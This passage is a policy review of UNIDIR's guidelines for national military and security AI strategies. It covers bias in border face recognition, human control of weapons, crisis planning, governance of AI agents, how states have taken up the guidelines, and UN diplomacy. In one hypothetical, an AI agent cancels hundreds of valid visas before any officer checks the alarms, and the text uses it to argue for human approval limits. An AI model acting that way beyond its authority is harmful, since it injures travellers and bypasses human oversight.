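An average can hide bias. Suppose 20,000 of the travellers belong to an ethnic group that hardly appears in the training data, and the system wrongly flags 3% of them and 0.5% of everyone else. That makes about 600 false alarms inside the group and 400 outside it. The total is almost the same as before, and overall accuracy is still 99%, but a fifth of the travellers now account for three-fifths of the false alarms. The audits in guideline 8.2 would reveal this only if they compared error rates by group. For that comparison, the agency needs data on ethnicity,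 at least for a test sample, and these data need protection too.

Guideline 8.5 distinguishes explainability, which means that users can understand a system's output, from traceability, which means that the state can reconstruct how developers built and tested the system. Afina suggests that states consider requiring both when they buy AI systems. Traceability is probably easier to obtain, because a supplier can hand over records even when nobody can explain why the system matched two faces.

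### Uses in defence and security

Afina asks states to define the offensive and defensive uses of AI in their defence sector, both in combat and outside it. For weapons, the strategy should set out guiding principles, and the state should write operational guidelines with specific rules of engagement. Software for surveillance, training and logistics needs its own rules and tests. The state should also explain how its use of AI affects arms control.

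For policing, she recommends a survey of existing and planned uses, regular audits and a means of redress for people the police have wronged. Surveillance has to meet the human rights tests of necessity and proportionality. Guideline 10.2 suggests an oversight body, periodic audits and public reports on the use of AI. The border agency's oversight body could ask whether 99 correct alarms justify scanning 100,000 faces, and whether a narrower list of wanted people would be enough. If the list includes data from other countries, guideline 10.3 calls for agreements on how each side may use and protect that data.

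Under the guidelines, the state makes an inventory of the AI systems in its critical infrastructure, listing their suppliers, the origin of their components and their maintenance plans. It then assesses the risks, such as attacks designed to deceive an AI system, and assigns an agency to write a plan for each sector. An inventory like this would be valuable for other AI systems too, because it records some of the dependencies that the procurement guidelines leave out.

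### Human control and limits on weapons

Under guideline 9.2, states should give their reasons for the uses of AI in weapons that they permit, limit or prohibit. Afina proposes no prohibitions herself. In guideline 5.8 she asks states to ensure "human control, judgment, oversight or involvement", but only "when appropriate". The "or" lets a state choose involvement instead of control, so an officer's approval of the general plan may be enough, even if no commander approves each target.

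There are good reasons for this restraint. Persi Paoli and Afina describe soft law as guidance that shapes behaviour without strict legal mandates, and UNIDIR's guidelines can do no more than that. States also disagree about autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the mandate of the UN expert group on these weapons ends in 2026, and states had yet to agree whether to start formal negotiations on new rules. If UNIDIR had taken a side, governments on the other side might have ignored its advice on testing and data too. The phrase "when appropriate" also makes some sense because the text covers logistics software as well as weapons.

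But because the guidelines are not binding, Afina could have been bolder. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report growing support for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Afina could have offered this as an option. Many states had endorsed the REAIM Blueprint a month earlier, and she could also have repeated its principle that humans can never transfer responsibility to machines.

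The guidelines' restraint is easier to defend for prohibitions than for human control. A research institute can leave it to governments to decide which weapons to ban, but "when appropriate" gives officials no test for when human control is needed. A strategy should therefore list the decisions a person must make and the information that person needs. For instance, a border officer should compare the photographs and check the traveller's documents before detaining anyone.

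### Preparing for emergencies

The last seven guidelines deal with failures and crises. The state should identify possible incidents, write a response plan and set up an inter-agency response team, modelled on the teams that respond to cyberattacks. Afina also recommends a system for recording what happened, who was involved and how they responded, so that agencies can revise their procedures. Regular exercises, including "red-teaming", in which a group plays the attacker, would test the plan.

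If an update raises the border system's false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, false alarms rise from 999 to 2,997. The response team needs to know who may switch the system off and how the border will work without it. Argüello recommends agreeing on criteria for suspension in advance. She also wants states to have channels to tell each other whether an incident was an accident, a malfunction or a deliberate act. Such channels are more urgent for a military system whose malfunction another state might mistake for an attack than for a border camera.

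Afina doesn't define an incident, so guards may not record a false alarm that they resolve in two minutes. They usually won't know when the system misses a wanted person, because it raises no alarm. The agency can estimate how many people the system misses only by regularly testing it with people whose photographs the agency has added to the list.

### What a strategy written now must add

UNIDIR's draft does not mention generative models, AI agents or nuclear command. Its general guidelines still apply to all of them, but some are poorly suited. Generative models, which produce text, images or code, are often trained on very large datasets that the buyer cannot inspect. A repository of approved training data helps little with such a model, so the state has to rely more on testing what the model does. A nuclear-armed state also has to decide for itself which warning and command tasks it will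 not use AI for.

AI agents need the most new work. UNIDIR's *From intelligence to agency* (2025) defines agentic AI as systems that pursue objectives and act autonomously to achieve them. Rickli and Knappe's *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a shift from a supportive tool to an "active executor". UNIDIR now treats the subject separately in *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026), which covers the capabilities of agents, their risks to peace and security, and ways to govern them. It was published on 5 November, about two weeks after the final version of the guidelines.

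In the border example, an agent could respond to an alarm by searching other databases, alerting foreign police and cancelling the traveller's visa. With 999 false alarms, it could cancel hundreds of valid visas before an officer checked any of the photographs. A strategy written now should specify which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. For example, the agent could search the databases alone, but an officer would decide whether to cancel the visa.

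The strategy should also limit what agents can access. Six cybersecurity agencies advise organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks and not to give them broad access to sensitive data, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. SIPRI warns that agents interacting at scale may be hard to predict and control, so testing has to change too. The border agency would have to test its agent together with those of the police and the visa office. It would also have to log every action so that investigators can find out which agent started a chain of errors and who authorised it.

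## The final version and what states have done with the guidelines

UNIDIR published the final version on 19 October 2026 under the same title as the draft, without the word "Draft". The publication page describes it in one sentence, as guidelines for national AI strategies "covering key technical, legal and political considerations", which would also fit the draft. That description leaves out the comments UNIDIR invited in 2024, the planned commentary on each guideline, and the reason the final version came out more than 21 months late.

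Because of the delay, governments had only the draft of UNIDIR's guidelines for almost two years, so any influence the guidelines had on strategies from that period must have come from the draft. By early December 2026, the final version had been out for less than seven weeks, too short a time for a government to have written and adopted a strategy with it.

### Have states used the guidelines?

UNIDIR's own promotion of the guidelines is the weakest evidence that they matter. Citations by other organisations are stronger evidence, and it is stronger still if governments cite the guidelines or work through them in a workshop. The strongest evidence would be a national strategy that follows the guidelines and credits them.

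UNIDIR has promoted its advice. Officials from France, Kenya and Singapore spoke at the launch in 2024, which shows interest but not adoption. UNIDIR also sent the UN Secretary-General a submission for his report on military AI, which sets out a ten-step road map that includes a section of national recommendations.

*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), a report on five regional consultations, contains some evidence that governments recognise the guidelines. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organised the consultations, with France, Kenya and Pakistan as partners, to prepare for the third REAIM summit. UNIDIR ran them in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York between May and December 2025. States described their policies, discussed what REAIM had achieved and proposed next steps. One proposal was to "acknowledge" UNIDIR's guidelines. Afina lists it under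 capacity-building, next to proposals for training instructors and for a UN index of how ready each country is.

This shows that some government representatives knew the draft and thought well of it. But Afina does not name them or say how many there were, and she is not a neutral source, since she wrote both the guidelines and the report. Acknowledging the draft also does not commit anyone to using it.

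Afina's survey of national policies describes many new strategies and tools but doesn't link any of them to the guidelines, so it doesn't provide the best kind of evidence. Participants gave REAIM some of the credit, saying that its Call to Action and Blueprint had informed work on national strategies and that many African strategies had emerged in 2024 and 2025, after an earlier round of REAIM consultations. The timing is weak evidence of REAIM's influence, because governments were writing AI strategies for many other reasons. Ministries may also have used UNIDIR's draft without saying so, and outsiders cannot check the strategies that governments keep secret.

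Similar wording in a national strategy would not establish whether the state had used UNIDIR's guidelines. A 2026 strategy might call for legal reviews, management of AI through its whole life cycle and a coordinating body. But the duty to review new weapons is decades older than the draft, and the life cycle approach also appears in the REAIM texts. A government could have taken the coordinating body from its own cybersecurity strategy, or consulted the December 2025 guidelines from Expertise France. The draft could also have borrowed from national strategies, since Afina reviewed existing ones before she wrote it.

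A footnote, a minister's statement or the record of a drafting workshop would be much better evidence that a state had used the guidelines. So would a state's adoption of an unusual part of them, such as repeated legal reviews for military systems that are not weapons, if the officials involved confirmed that the idea came from the guidelines.

### What national policies look like now

Afina reports "significant progress" in national policies since early 2024. In a footnote she names eight countries whose strategies came up in the consultations: Azerbaijan, Egypt, Ghana, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Philippines and Viet Nam. Some of these are general AI strategies that may also apply to the armed forces, so the eight countries may not all have one specifically for defence.

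Other governments deal with AI in a national security strategy or a defence plan. Some were writing a military doctrine on AI, and one had a framework for judging whether AI in its defence sector was trustworthy. A state can follow much of UNIDIR's advice without issuing a document called a national strategy, so the number of strategies is a poor measure of progress. Afina mostly writes of "a number of states" and gives no totals. Her evidence also comes from what governments said about themselves in front of neighbouring states.

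The consultations support UNIDIR's decision to cover security as well as defence. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the discussion extended to policing, border security and organised crime, because some armed forces there mainly do non-combat work, such as building airports. Participants from several regions also saw conflicts within states as a greater danger than wars between them. A strategy written only for conventional war would leave out many of these governments' concerns.

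States also gave a more concrete reason for having a strategy than most of those in the draft. Governments with a national position on AI said it had made endorsing the REAIM texts easier, while some without one said the lack of a position was an obstacle. Several governments had no ministry with clear responsibility for military AI, and invitations sent to different ministries of the same government caused friction between those ministries. These experiences support Afina's advice to settle early who does what.

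Lack of money, staff and infrastructure remained a problem. Participants pointed to cuts in international aid and asked which institution could still deliver training. But some of the good practices they shared were fairly cheap. One state had set up a unit in its armed forces to ensure that military AI complies with humanitarian law, and others had each appointed a single contact point for capacity-building. A small state could more easily appoint a contact point than staff all the groups in the draft.

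### What buyers want from suppliers

Most of the states consulted expected to buy military AI from abroad. To find out what they would ask of a supplier, UNIDIR ran an exercise in which participants played officials of a state in an escalating conflict. They had two months to buy three systems:

- electronic warfare equipment that disrupts an enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals
- a swarm of uncrewed vehicles for surveillance
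- decision-support software that helps commanders decide, among other things, when to use force

For each system, every participant chose three of ten possible safeguards. Experts from companies, universities and civil society voted alongside the state delegations.

| Safeguard | Support |
|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | High for decision support |
| Regular performance reviews | High for the swarm |
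| Independent third-party review | Low for all three systems |
| Buyer takes over maintenance | High for electronic warfare |
| Buyer takes over decommissioning | Low for all three systems |
| Access to training data, test methods and other information from before deployment | High for all three systems |
| Digital forensics after an incident | Varied by region for decision support |
| Supplier responsible for lasting reliability | High for all three systems |
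| Supplier discloses new vulnerabilities | Varied by region for decision support |
| Supplier keeps a "backdoor" to monitor the system | Low for all three systems |

Afina gives the results as shares of each region's votes, which are easy to misread because each person had three votes per system. If 20 people voted in a region, they would cast 60 votes on each system. A safeguard that 12 of them chose would receive 12 of the 60 votes, or 20%, even though 60% of the participants had chosen it. No safeguard can receive more than a third of the votes, and an even split would give each one 10%.

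Shares allow comparisons between regions of different sizes, but one person counts for more in a small group. A single vote moves a share by about 3.3 percentage points in a group of 10 participants, but by only about 0.7 in a group of 50. Afina rightly treats the results as a sign of participants' priorities, not as the positions of their regions.

Participants' strong demand for information from before deployment fits the draft's advice on traceability. They wanted to see the training data partly to check whether a system built abroad reflected local conditions. They also wanted the commander's screen to define its terms clearly. If the software displays a "success rate", for example, the user needs to know what counts as a success. The supplier's "99% accuracy" in the border example raised the same problem.

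Some of the preferences conflict. Many participants wanted the buyer to take over maintenance completely, but most of them also said their states lacked the people and technology to maintain advanced systems. A backdoor would help the supplier find faults but would also give a foreign company continuing access to a military system, which is the kind of dependency Argüello warns against.

Preferences also differed by region. Participants from West Asia and the Middle East strongly favoured taking over maintenance and gave almost no votes to third-party review. Several explained that government agencies do much of the region's research and development. Participants from Europe and North America were more open to third-party review and showed little interest in taking over maintenance.

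Low support for a safeguard did not mean that participants thought it useless. With three votes and two months, some chose what seemed most urgent for operations. Others valued outside reviews but worried about secrecy, and suggested vetting the reviewers or giving the job to a parliamentary body. This is a good argument for deciding such matters in a strategy, because officials in a hurry will probably leave out third-party review and plans for retiring a system unless the rules already require them.

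In the second part of the exercise, the system caused harm after it was bought and deployed. Participants wanted to be able to suspend it at once, investigate the cause and establish whether the supplier was liable. They considered liability after the sale especially important for buyers in the Global South, who might otherwise have no legal way to pursue a foreign company. The European and North American group ran out of time for this part.

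### The policies of six nuclear powers

The consultations provide little information about individual countries, but a preliminary study that UNIDIR commissioned from Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, covers the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain and India. All six have nuclear weapons and large armed forces, so the study is of limited help to a state with few AI specialists.

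Rivalry affects how other governments read a policy. In discussing the Biden administration, Perry World House cites an international statement whose signatories included Britain, Japan and all EU states, and argues that such statements are hard to separate from competition with China. The administration was also pursuing economic "decoupling" and a stronger semiconductor industry, and Chinese officials could reasonably have judged American intentions by these measures as well as by the statement. This weakens UNIDIR's argument that publishing a strategy builds confidence, at least between rivals.

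The study should be used with some care. It describes the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping as a ban on AI control of autonomous weapons, but Afina reports that the agreement concerned human control of nuclear weapons.

### How diplomacy has changed since the draft

When UNIDIR launched the draft, REAIM was the main international forum on military AI as a whole. The UN General Assembly took up the subject two months later. In resolution 79/239, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), member states affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. National strategies therefore have to provide for legal checks that begin before a system enters service.

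Bruun and colleagues describe how discussion of AI spread during 2025 to more forums inside and outside the UN, and how talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York. In the consultations, many states said they preferred to keep formal deliberations within the UN, particularly those with little money and few staff for additional meetings.

In November 2025 the UN's First Committee approved two resolutions on military AI over opposition from the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The General Assembly then adopted the more general one, resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the other opponents were Burundi, Israel and North Korea. The second resolution, which is not binding, calls on nuclear-armed states to maintain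 human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. UNIDIR's draft does not mention this specific limit.

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Beforehand, states had disagreed about whether its outcome text should remain general or be detailed enough to guide national work. Many participants in the consultations also wanted REAIM to move from principles to practice. In its account of the summit, UNIDIR (2026) highlighted its work with regions and industry.

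*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June for the first UN gathering devoted to military AI. Resolution 80/58 had set up the meeting as an informal exchange. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, states were to discuss opportunities, challenges, proposed norms and next steps, and a factual summary would then go to the First Committee. The meeting therefore could not set requirements for national strategies, but a government with a strategy would have found it easier to take part because it would have had an agreed position to present.

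The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could lead to a single, more permanent forum. The many existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance to agree on common norms are obstacles.

UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, said all five major nuclear powers have funded the institute's new Centre of Excellence, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). So the United States and Russia helped fund UNIDIR's work on military AI even though they had voted against the UN resolution. Funding research and discussion is easier for a government than accepting a process that might produce new rules.

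The final version of the guidelines came out three days before the planned launch of the centre's new forum on military AI. ABC News reported that Geiss was vague about what the forum would do but announced two other projects, one on responsible behaviour by industry and one on the misuse of AI by armed groups. Participants in the 2025 consultations had asked for work on both topics.

The centre includes UNIDIR's AI Policy Portal but places no obligations on national strategies. If governments told UNIDIR which guidelines they had used, UNIDIR could record this next to each strategy in the portal, and other states could see which advice had worked.
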